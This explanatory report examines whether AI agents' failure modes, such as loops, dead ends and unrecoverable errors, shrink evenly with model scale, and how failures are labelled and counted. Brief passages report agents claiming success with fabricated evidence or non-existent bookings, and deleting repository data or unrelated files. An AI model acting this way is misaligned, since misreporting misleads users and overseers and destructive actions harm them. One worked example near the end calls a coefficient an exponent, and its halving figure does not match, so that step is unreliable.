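# Do AI Agents' Failures Shrink Evenly as Models Grow, or Do Some Kinds Persist?

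## Agents, their failures and the meanings of scale

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It runs a command, clicks a button or moves a robot's arm, then receives the result before producing its next step. People use agents to repair software, operate websites and search for information. Agents fail in recognisable ways, such as repeating a useless command, working for an hour without getting anywhere, or deleting a folder that nobody can recover. Larger and newer models fail less often overall, but not every kind of failure necessarily shrinks at the same pace. Some kinds might persist after the rest have mostly gone, and users could not rely on the next model to remove them.

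### One task, done properly

The model alone only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the *harness* (or "scaffold"), does the rest. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists its many jobs, which include deciding what the model sees, which tools it may call, how results come back and when the run may stop. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together.

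Terminal-Bench is a collection of command-line tasks for testing agents. In one short task, the agent must build a small website inside an existing git repository (a folder whose history the program git records) and commit the pages, which means storing them in that history. The harness sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. The model writes a line or two of reasoning and then a command, called the action, which might find the repository and move into it. The harness runs the command and adds its output, called the observation, to the text that the model receives for its next step. In later steps, the model creates a branch, writes the pages and commits them.

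The cycle ends when the model declares the work finished or when the run hits a limit. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allowed 300 steps per task. The full record of reasoning, actions and observations is called the *trajectory*. It doesn't prove that the agent succeeded. In Anthropic's example, a trajectory can end with the agent saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no such booking.

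### The same task, failing in three ways

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe a run of this task with GPT-5. At step 2, the command to move into the repository failed without printing anything. The agent carried on as if it had worked and wrote the whole site in the wrong folder. Nothing looked wrong until step 23, when git returned a "not a git repository" error. Three invented continuations of that run follow.

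A *loop* is repetition of the same or equivalent actions without progress, as when an agent keeps issuing the same git command and getting the same message. A program that detects loops needs a more precise rule. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted any stretch of three or more consecutive turns with the same tool and exactly the same arguments, and found one in 12.4% of one model's samples and 28.9% of another's. The harness that Fan and colleagues built allows more repetition. It issues a reminder after five identical calls and ends the run after eight identical failing ones. Both rules miss an agent that repeats a command with a different harmless option each time, which is why the definition has to include equivalent actions.

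Agents that get stuck in a loop sometimes recover. In *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), a test in which models travel between Wikipedia pages by following links, Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the easy tasks and recovered in 62% of those cases. Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped in 73% of the medium tasks, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of those cases and Llama in 17%.

In another continuation the agent keeps varying its commands. It inspects the pages, rewrites the style sheet and reinstalls git, but never checks which folder it is in. One copy command would still fix everything. This is a *dead end*, a state in which the agent makes no further progress although the task can still be completed. (A loop that lasts until the step limit also leaves the run in a dead end, so the term is most useful for runs that stall without repeating themselves.) Agents in dead ends seldom give up. Zhao and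 colleagues looked at what agents did after the point beyond which the researchers saw no recovery. Only 18% of failed runs stopped quickly, while 24% went on repairing the wrong problem and another 28% ran checks that could no longer change the result. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a test of software repair, is consistent with this, as the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the median solved run.

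In the last continuation, the agent blames the message on corrupt git data and deletes the repository's hidden data folder, which held the only copy of the history, so no later step can commit the site to that history. An *unrecoverable error* is an action that makes the task impossible to complete or does damage that cannot be undone. The second condition is needed because an agent could delete somebody's unrelated files to free disk space and still commit the site and pass every test. Whether an error is unrecoverable also depends on the environment, since with a backup the same deletion can be undone in a few minutes. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) treats reversibility as a good criterion for deciding which actions should wait for the user's confirmation.

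Researchers often use the word more loosely. Zhao and colleagues call an error "empirically unrecoverable" when they observed no recovery after it, though they acknowledge that recovery may have been possible. By their usage the real run was lost from step 6, although the stricter definition puts it in a dead end, since the agent could have moved the files. A plain error is different from both. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error only if it leads away from any path to a solution, but allows a later step to offset it. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 71% of the successful runs recovered from at least one such error.

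Loops, dead ends and unrecoverable errors are broad classes of failure. A *failure mode* is any named kind of failure that a reader can recognise in a trajectory, and lists of failure modes are longer. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ten, including "premature termination", where the agent stops before the task is complete, and "termination miss", where it continues after the task is complete.

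### Four things called scale

When people say that failures shrink "with scale", they may mean any of four things.

The oldest meaning of *scale* is model size, measured by the number of *parameters*, the numerical values that training adjusts. This report uses *scale* in that sense unless it says otherwise. The count is less simple than it looks because many recent models use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time. The count is usually secret for the most capable models, and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) notes that frontier laboratories have stopped reporting it.

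*Training compute* is the amount of arithmetic that went into training, and outsiders can estimate it. The usual approximation is

$$C = 6 \times N \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. A model with 30 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens thus takes as much compute as one with 120 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens, about $3.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The two differ fourfold in size and not at all in compute.

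*Thinking at run time* is the text a trained model writes for itself before it acts. The amount of thinking can change while the model stays the same. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a web agent's success rate rose from about 24.3% with a budget of 256 thinking tokens to about 32.5% with 8,192. But more thinking does not reduce every kind of failure. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini reports of bugs that did not exist, so the right response was to leave the code alone. The model did so in 61.5% of cases at the lowest thinking effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference smaller than the margin of error of about 7 points. Changing the wording of the prompt had a larger effect.

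Scale can also mean *release date*, with this year's model compared to last year's. Most users experience progress this way, but it is the hardest of the four meanings to interpret, because a new release may be larger, may have had more training compute and different training data, and may think for longer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) tried to separate some of these factors for 809 models, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Training compute accounted for 32% of the differences between models overall, and for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Yet even after allowing for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into score 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. These percentages describe exam scores and do not carry over to agents' failures,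 but a newer agent may likewise improve for reasons that have little to do with size.

With agents, the harness changes along with the model. Anthropic describes an engineer who built a harness that split long programming jobs into short stretches of work. The engineer removed that structure when the more capable Opus 4.6 came out. Someone who compared the old product with the new one would credit the model with the combined effect of both changes.

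The size of that distortion is disputed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the tasks in a software benchmark under one harness and 55.4% under another. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, are sceptical of such gaps because most come from single runs, and ten runs of the same setup can differ by up to 6 points. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On their larger set of tasks, eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points, and on the hardest tasks, switching harnesses changed about as many outcomes as rerunning the same setup. There were some larger gaps, but their direction varied with the model. The OpenCode harness trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model and led a rival by 14 with another.

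Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, found a much larger effect when the model was restricted to a short memory. A harness that trimmed old results and responded when work stalled raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 out of 169. It is likely that mature harnesses perform about equally well on average, but that a harness that removes a specific obstacle can make a large difference.

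For single failure modes the average is a poor guide anyway. Fan and colleagues ran three sizes of one model family, Nemotron-3, on 500 software repairs, with and without a component that keeps a written plan in front of the model. They counted the runs that ended before the agent had edited any file:

| Nemotron-3 model | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 68.6% | 27.8% |
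| 120 billion | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| 550 billion | 1.4% | 2.4% |

Without the plan, most of the improvement comes between the small and middle models. With it, nearly all of the improvement comes after the middle model. Two studies that each tested only one of these conditions would have reached confident but different conclusions about how this failure depends on model size.

This is a *same-family comparison*, in which the models differ in size but share a design and, as far as possible, a training recipe. It is the cleanest evidence available on the effect of size. But Fan and colleagues warn that size is an imperfect proxy for capability, since differences in training may also contribute to the trend.

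### Four patterns the failures could follow

Suppose that an agent loops in 20% of its runs with a small model, 10% with a medium one and 5% with a large one. Its unrecoverable errors start at 4% of runs. They could then go in four directions (the figures are invented):

| Pattern | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| All failures fall in proportion | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| All fall, at different speeds | 4% | 3% | 2.3% |
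| Some reach a floor | 4% | 2.5% | 2.1% |
| Some rise | 4% | 5% | 6% |

If all failures shrink at the same rate as models grow, waiting for a better model works against all of them, and a safeguard is useful only in the meantime. If the rates differ, a user can wait for the loops to fade but should have a safeguard against the failures that shrink slowly, such as an automatic backup before every deletion. If a failure's rate levels off above zero, that safeguard is needed permanently. If a failure becomes more common with scale, the safeguard has to be in place before the user upgrades to a larger model.

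Harmful failures can become more common as agents get stronger. A weak agent that stalls at step 5 never reaches the dangerous command at step 40, so a stronger one has more opportunities to do harm, even if it is more careful at each of them.

Published failure counts often give some evidence that failures decline unevenly, but not enough to settle the question. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of agents in many languages, the smallest models most often failed by reaching the step limit, and the stronger ones by producing wrong output. Unwanted edits to other data remained a substantial share of failures for all of them. But these figures are fractions of the failed runs, and a fraction can hold steady while the number of failures drops.

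A *residue* is a failure mode whose rate falls much more slowly than the others or stops falling. The unrecoverable errors in the second and third rows would both qualify, but their rates approach different values as scale grows without limit. The value a failure rate approaches is its *asymptote*. If the asymptote is zero, a large enough model makes the failure as rare as anyone likes. A *floor* is an asymptote above zero. Floors can come from outside the model. Anthropic's guide mentions tasks whose tests expected a file in a location that the instructions didn't specify, which an agent can't reliably guess at any scale.

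A *plateau* is a range of scale over which the rate shows no measurable fall, and it may end. The right-hand column of the Nemotron-3 table contains one. Between 30 and 120 billion parameters the rate went from 27.8% to 24.4%, a difference that chance could easily produce in 500 tasks, but at 550 billion it was 2.4%. Someone who had tested only the two smaller models might have concluded that the rate had a floor at about a quarter of all runs.

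Mistakes of this sort waste work. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up long jobs early as it neared the limit of its context window, so they built a mechanism into the harness that cleared the context. Opus 4.5 no longer behaved this way, and the engineers wrote that the mechanism had become "dead weight". Waiting for a better model would also have wasted time if the failure had already reached its floor.

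## How failures are labelled and counted

To learn whether loops fade faster than unrecoverable errors, researchers have to identify and count both in the trajectories. Two people can read the same run and identify different failures. Even with the same labels, a kind of failure can appear to become more or less common depending on what the counts are divided by.

### Rules, readers and judges

A fixed rule, such as flagging three identical calls in a row, is the easiest way to label a trajectory and always gives the same result. But it checks only the form of the actions, not their purpose. In Fan and colleagues' harness, two calls count as identical only if their arguments match byte for byte. An agent that reads a long file page by page doesn't set off the detector, because each call specifies a different starting line.

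Loosening the rule to catch loops with small variations can produce false positives. In *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) tested agents on simulated iPhone apps and tried a rule that flagged three or more near-identical actions in a row. It worked well for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a small open model whose loops were obvious. When asked to set an alarm, the agent made the same swipe on the time picker 38 times. With frontier models, the rule also flagged harmless behaviour, such as scrolling down a long list or tapping twice in nearly the same place. The researchers therefore reported a loop count for Qwen3.5 but not for the frontier models. That was wise, because applying the rule to every model would have counted some of the strong models' ordinary scrolling as looping and made loops seem more persistent than they were.

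People can tell a useful scroll from a useless one, but they are slow, and the runs that Zhao and colleagues studied contained more than 63,000 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 therefore drafted the annotations and cited its evidence, then two people independently checked each failed run and settled the labels. Because both people started from the same draft, some of their agreement may come from the draft and not from the run. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a test of agents by government AI safety institutes, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) kept the models' verdicts off the main annotation sheet to avoid influencing the annotators.

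The third option is to let a language model, called a *judge*, do the labelling alone. How well this works depends heavily on what the judge receives. Fan and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the bug report, the source files that the correct repair had changed, the agent's own changes and the last part of the trajectory. The model had to name the earliest stage at which the agent's repair went wrong. Having the correct repair for comparison makes this much easier.

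Bi and colleagues found that judges without such help did badly. The best, GPT-5.1, named the failure correctly only 18% of the time. Their tool, AgentScope, turns the trajectory into a graph of steps, runs a separate check for each failure mode, and then picks the error that best explains the outcome. Its accuracy on runs with injected failures was higher, at 28% to 54%, but many labels were still wrong.

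Even deciding whether a run passed or failed can be difficult. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, two judge models disagreed with human annotators on 15–36% and 23–41% of runs, depending on the language of the task. The judges were usually more lenient than the annotators. In one case a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still classified the run as an outright refusal.

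### How well the labellers agree

The percentage of cases in which two labellers agree is a flattering measure, because they would often agree by luck. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed fraction of agreement, and $p_e$ is the fraction expected if the two labellers had chosen labels at random, each using every label as often as they did in practice. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values above about 0.6 count as substantial agreement.

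Jang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, with human annotators on 128 runs. The judge and the humans agreed on whether the task had succeeded in 114 runs, or 89.1%. The humans marked 35.2% of the runs as successes and the judge marked 39.1%, so by chance they would have agreed on 53.2% of runs (0.352 × 0.391 for successes plus 0.648 × 0.609 for failures). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.891 − 0.532) / (1 − 0.532), or about 0.77.

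The correction matters most for rare labels, and most failure modes are rare. Suppose two labellers each mark a random 5% of runs as loops. They will agree on 90.5% of runs, nearly always because neither marked a loop. If they agree on 92% instead, kappa is only 0.16. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on reasoning problems, reports a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa. Two human raters applied 17 error codes to 42 trajectories and agreed 86.8% of the time, but their kappa was 0.472. The model that did the labelling at scale agreed with the humans slightly better than they agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.538.

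Larger studies have reached somewhat better agreement. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 200 failed runs for 12 failure modes and reached a kappa of 0.66. A judge model then labelled 6,028 runs, although its kappa against the settled human labels was only 0.51. The researchers merged six of the twelve modes into "others" because each had a kappa below 0.5. Zhao and colleagues report kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, the highest range of these studies, though with the shared drafts.

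High kappa values also tend to come after practice. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts reached 0.85 in the last of five rounds of labelling. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), initial agreement was about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because of ambiguous boundary cases. Training annotators makes sense, but a kappa from the final round measures agreement among people who have already resolved their differences, so new annotators given the same definitions would probably agree less.

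The failure mode seems to be the hardest part to label. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students labelled 50 unsafe runs. On average, they matched the benchmark's final labels 84.7% of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm it caused, but only 67.3% of the time on the failure mode. Two language models in *BenchTrace* (2026) had the same difficulty, with kappas for the failure mode between 0.23 and 0.64 depending on the task.

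Wrong labels do more than add noise, because they can produce a floor that isn't there. If a judge catches a fraction $s$ of the real cases and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of the other runs, then a true rate $r$ appears as

$$m = s\,r + f\,(1 - r).$$

Suppose a hypothetical judge catches 90% of loops and wrongly flags 3% of runs without one. If the true rate of loops falls from 20% to 2%, the measured rate falls from about 20% to about 5%. If loops disappear, the judge will still wrongly flag 3% of runs, however large the model is.

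The correction is simple only if $s$ and $f$ are the same for every agent, and they may not be. Jang and colleagues' judge had a kappa of 0.77 on runs by Claude Opus 4.6, 0.60 on runs by GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.49 on runs by Gemini 3 Flash. The last two figures come from only 32 runs each, so part of the gap could be chance. Still, researchers who want to compare models should check their judge on each model's runs. A larger judge won't necessarily agree better with humans. When the team used the full GPT-5.4 as a judge, kappa dropped to 0.51 because it marked 27 runs as failures that humans had passed.

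### One run can contain several failures

A failed run usually contains more than one mistake, so researchers must decide which to label. Fan and colleagues label the earliest failed stage. Zhao and colleagues label the *decisive error*, the one that determined the failure, which may come after errors the agent repaired. Zhou and colleagues, like Shi and colleagues, allow several labels per run, so the percentages in both studies can add up to more than 100.

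Labelling failures only by cause can leave out a failure mode such as looping. Zhao and colleagues sort decisive errors into nine causes, such as acting on a false assumption or lacking some piece of knowledge, and looping isn't one of them. They use a separate set of labels for what the agent mostly did once the run was lost. By those labels, 15% of failed runs kept repeating the same approach, and these runs accounted for 29% of all wasted steps.

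Labelling only the main behaviour in each failed run gives lower counts than labelling every behaviour that occurs in it. Claiming success with fabricated evidence was the main behaviour in 15% of the failed runs but occurred in 26% of them.

Labelling failed runs by their first mistake becomes more biased as agents improve. Bi and colleagues point out that capable agents often correct an early slip, so the first mistake may be unrelated to the failure. Comparing weak and strong agents by first mistakes could therefore attribute the strong agents' failures to errors they had already corrected.

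### Share, rate and conditional rate

Once the labels exist, there are three different things to divide by. Suppose that $k$ runs show a failure mode, out of $N$ runs in total, of which $F$ failed and $R$ got far enough for this failure to occur. (Assume for simplicity that every run with the failure mode failed.) Then

$$\text{share} = \frac{k}{F}, \qquad \text{rate} = \frac{k}{N}, \qquad \text{conditional rate} = \frac{k}{R}.$$

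A failure mode's share of all failures is useful for deciding what to fix next in a particular agent, but it is a poor guide to change over time. When each failed run gets one label, the shares add up to 100%, so if one failure mode becomes less common, the shares of the others rise even if those failures happen as often as before.

The rate is the fraction of all tasks that end in a given kind of failure, which is what a user experiences. It equals the share multiplied by the fraction of runs that fail. The conditional rate is closer to a measure of skill because it leaves out runs in which the agent never had the chance to make the mistake.

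Published terms don't always match these definitions. Zhou and colleagues' "repetition rate" is a share, since they compute it over wrong answers only. Pooling several models can also make this share misleading. On one set of questions, repetition appeared in a smaller share of wrong answers with the OpenCode harness than with ZeroClaw for each of the three models. The pooled shares were close, at 36.8% for OpenCode and 39.4% for ZeroClaw, because the two sets of wrong answers came from the three models in different proportions.

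Counting steps instead of trajectories can distort the results even more. In one group of 75 failed trajectories from the same study, 61.0% of all steps were tool uses, but all of those tool uses came from a single very long trajectory. When Zhou and colleagues calculated the percentage for each trajectory separately, the average was 1.3%.

### A worked example with three sizes of one model

Fan and colleagues took their 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public Python projects. For each of the three Nemotron-3 sizes, their judge sorted every unresolved run by the earliest stage that went wrong: finding the right file, finding the right lines, writing the patch (the change to the code), or verifying it. The figures below are for their main setting, in which the agent kept a written plan and had the full set of tools and a context window of 128,000 tokens.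 Rows marked "calculated" are derived from the published shares and totals.

| | 30B | 120B | 550B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved tasks, out of 500 | 374 | 280 | 171 |
| Patch failures, share of unresolved runs | 32.4% | 44.6% | 64.9% |
| Patch failures, rate over all runs (calculated) | 24% | 25% | 22% |
| Patch failures, conditional rate (calculated) | 47% | 36% | 25% |
| File-finding failures, share of unresolved runs | 56.3% | 44.3% | 16.4% |
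| File-finding failures, rate over all runs (calculated) | 42% | 25% | 6% |

The smallest model left 374 of its 500 runs unresolved. About 121 of those (32.4%) were patch failures, which is 24% of all runs. The conditional rate excludes runs that never reached the patch stage. The agent missed the file in 56.3% of the unresolved runs and found the file but missed the lines in another 9.1%, about 245 runs in total. It found the right place in the remaining 255 of the 500 runs, and the 121 patch failures are 47% of those.

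As a share of all failures, patch failures double as the model grows, which could be mistaken for larger models getting worse at writing patches. As a share of all runs, they seem to stay about level, at 24%, 25% and 22%. These differences are small enough to be chance, especially as each model attempted each task once. Among runs where the agent found the right lines, the patch failure rate clearly falls, and at 550 billion parameters it is about half what it is at 30 billion.

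All three descriptions are correct, but the conditional rate explains the other two. Larger models write better patches but also reach the patch stage far more often, so the two effects nearly cancel in the rate over all runs. File-finding has no earlier stage, so its rate needs no such correction, and it fell by a factor of more than seven over the same range. Both skills improve with size in this family, but at very different speeds.

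The conditional rate also has a weakness, because the models reached the patch stage on different tasks. The smallest model reached it on about 255 tasks, presumably those where the bug was easiest to find, and the largest on about 452. If bugs that are hard to find are also hard to fix, the largest model had a harder set of tasks, and its advantage on the same tasks would be bigger than 25% against 47%. A fair test would use only the tasks on which all three models found the right lines.

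Labelling only the earliest failure also hides whatever would have gone wrong later. The smallest model never located 245 of the bugs, so we don't know how well it would have patched them. If it had been shown the right lines and had failed at the patch as often as it did elsewhere, it would have had about 116 more patch failures, and patch failures would have occurred in 47% of all runs instead of 24%. So a model that improved only at finding files would have more patch failures.

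The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Three people checked a total of 50 of the judge's stage labels, and their agreement with the judge, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.813 to 1.000 across three batches. The batches did not overlap, so we cannot tell how well the three people would have agreed with each other. Errors on this scale might easily shift a rate by a point or two, but they could not explain a fall from 42% to 6%. Some of the unresolved tasks may also be broken, in which case no model could solve them.

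### What planning and tools do to the counts

The same study makes it possible to check whether the pattern survives a change of harness. In one variant, Fan and colleagues took away the written plan. In another, they kept the plan but took away the ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files, which left the agent to do everything through the command line. The same arithmetic gives these figures for patch failures, in order of model size:

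| Harness | Rate over all runs (calculated) | Conditional rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and full tools | 24%, 25%, 22% | 47%, 36%, 25% |
| No plan | 16%, 23%, 19% | 52%, 32%, 21% |
| Command line only | 12%, 23%, 17% | 52%, 34%, 20% |

The conditional rates fall in every row, by similar amounts. In the last two rows, the rate over all runs rises between the small and the middle model, which on its own would look like a failure that gets worse with size. The smallest model had few patch failures in these variants because it seldom got as far as writing a patch. It failed at file-finding in about 64% of all runs without the plan and about 69% with only the command line.

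The plan reduced different failures in the smallest and largest models. It kept the 30-billion-parameter model from stopping too early, raising its median run from five turns to 40 and the share of tasks it solved from 13.6% to 25.2%. The two larger models solved slightly fewer tasks with the plan than without it, but the differences could be due to chance. For the largest model, the plan mainly saved money by reducing excessive checking. It cut the median run from 108 turns to 74 and the cost by about 30%, mostly by removing repeated checks after the edit was done.

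The tools had an even more uneven effect. With only the command line, the smallest model solved 10.2% of the tasks and the largest solved 69.4%. The largest model did significantly better than with the full set of tools, when it solved 65.8%, and at less than half the cost. The smallest model struggled partly because it tried to call tools that it had learned in training but that this harness didn't provide. On Terminal-Bench, 66% of its command-line runs ended after such attempts.

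In the Nemotron-3 family, dependence on ready-made tools shrank as models grew, and by 120 billion parameters losing the tools made little difference. But Mistral-Medium-3.5, which Fan and colleagues also tested, still depended on them at 128 billion parameters. With the full set of tools it solved 68.6% of the tasks, more than the Nemotron model four times its size. With only the command line it solved 45.4%, and the share of runs that ended without a single edit rose from 1.2% to 32.8%. Size alone can't explain this failure, because the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model is nearly the same size and largely avoided it.

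## What theory predicts about the decline of failures

In the Nemotron-3 family, some failures declined much faster than others, but three model sizes are too few to show where each decline ends. Theory can't settle that either, but it can show which patterns follow from simple assumptions and which observations would rule them out.

### How small errors limit long tasks

Imagine an agent that gets each step right with probability $p$. Assume that $p$ stays the same throughout the task, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. The agent then gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and $t$ steps right with probability $p^t$. To find the length $H$ that it completes with probability $s$, set $p^H = s$ and take logarithms:

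$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call $H$ the horizon length. It grows very quickly once $p$ is close to 1:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

For small error rates, the length of task an agent completes half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times as long, even though a gain of less than one percentage point might barely show on a test of single steps. As Sinha and colleagues point out, progress on long tasks can therefore stay exponential while progress on single steps seems to be slowing.

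By the same arithmetic, an error rate that stops falling limits the length of tasks that agents can complete reliably. If some fatal error persists in 0.1% of steps however large the model is, every model will fail more than half the time on tasks longer than about 693 steps. A 50-step task will fail in about 5% of runs.

An uneven decline has a similar effect. If an agent makes a fatal error in 1% of its steps, with 0.9 percentage points from endless loops and 0.1 from destructive commands, eliminating the loops raises its horizon from 69 steps to 693. After that, only reducing destructive commands can raise it further.

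Real agents often recover from errors, as they did in most of the successful runs in *Failure as a Process*. If an agent repairs nine out of ten errors, an error rate of 1% per step does no more harm than a rate of 0.1% without repairs. So even if the number of errors stops falling as models grow, the number of failed runs may keep falling, because larger models may get better at repairing errors. When errors are unrecoverable, the only remedy is to make fewer of them. This is a reason to suspect that they decline more slowly than loops or dead ends, though not a strong one, since nothing in the formula prevents a larger model from learning to avoid them.

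The $p^t$ law, which assumes that steps are independent and equally reliable, does badly in experiments. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeat simple operations many times without tools, such as replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of the alphabet. The law did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed almost perfect on short strings and then collapsed faster than the law predicts, at lengths between 7 and 344.

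Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, used eight repetitive tasks and about 200,000 prompts, and also found that assuming independent errors fitted the data poorly. They suggest that small inaccuracies build up in the model's attention mechanism, which picks out the relevant parts of the input, and cause a wrong answer once they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable quantities, one for the noise and one for the number of plausible wrong answers. It fitted most of the data well but failed completely in one case. In agents, one error can also lead to others.

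If agents behave like this, measuring $p$ on short tasks and extrapolating with the horizon formula will overestimate their success on long ones. But the models in these two studies got no feedback from an environment, so the results don't show how large the effect is for agents.

### Do agents have a half-life?

The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to agents uses data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. METR gave agents a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated how long a skilled person needs for each. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the agent completes half the time.

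Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant *hazard*, meaning the chance of failing in the next minute of human time if it has not failed already. The agent's half-life is then its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its chance of success halves each time a task lengthens by that amount. Under this model, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured horizons were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

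Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting mistakes. Ord also mentioned a more mundane explanation, that the human data combine results from people of different ability.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which success on a task of length $t$ is

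$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale, and $\kappa$ determines whether the hazard falls during the task ($\kappa < 1$), stays constant ($\kappa = 1$) or rises ($\kappa > 1$). All the agents had a $\kappa$ below 1. For the best agents it was between 0.6 and 0.9, and for humans it was about 0.37. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but Hamilton found no relation between model size and $\kappa$, and warned that the data for weaker models were limited.

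In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. Reliability remained very uncertain, because METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long.

The retreat from a constant hazard may have been premature, because the average hazard can fall even when the hazard on each task is constant. Suppose half of an invented set of tasks are hard and half are easy. The agent has a 50% chance of failing in each ten minutes of a hard task and a 5% chance in each ten minutes of an easy one. Both chances stay constant. Averaged over all the tasks, its chance of failing is 27.5% in the first ten minutes, 20.5% in the next ten for the runs that survive, and 14.8% in the ten after that. The hazard seems to fall because a growing share of the surviving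 runs are on easy tasks.

Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ of 1 or less, and that a mixture of rising hazards can too. The values Hamilton found therefore can't show that agents become safer as a task goes on.

Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, a second run will always match the first. If tasks of the same length are equally hard, a second run is as likely to succeed after a failure as after a success. Agreement between runs therefore measures how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao used this measure to reanalyse METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the results suggested a rising hazard.

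Even this assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps would be on their own. Zhao tested this assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of simple calculations. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. With gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was about twice as large. These results show that the assumption can fail, though the chains were not agent tasks. Researchers usually can't detect this from a pass-or-fail result at the end of each task.

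The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The type of task also matters. METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for its software and research tasks.

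The constant-hazard formula is still a useful rule of thumb for task lengths within a few multiples of the 50% horizon, but it's a poor basis for claims about 99% reliability. None of this work separates one failure mode from another. If better models get stuck in loops less often but delete just as many files, a success curve shows only the net improvement.

### How a slow decline can look like a floor

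Two failure modes with different rates of decline are enough to produce something that resembles a floor. Let $x$ be model size relative to some starting point, and let each failed run show exactly one of the two modes, so that their rates add up:

$$F(x) = 0.40\,x^{-0.7} + 0.10\,x^{-0.1}.$$

The exponent determines how fast a failure mode declines as the model grows. The mode with an exponent of 0.40 halves each time the model becomes about 5.7 times larger, but the mode with an exponent of 0.10 halves only when the model becomes 1,024 times larger.

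| Relative size | Fast mode | Slow mode | Total failures | Slow mode's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| 10 | 8.0% | 7.9% | 16% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 94% |

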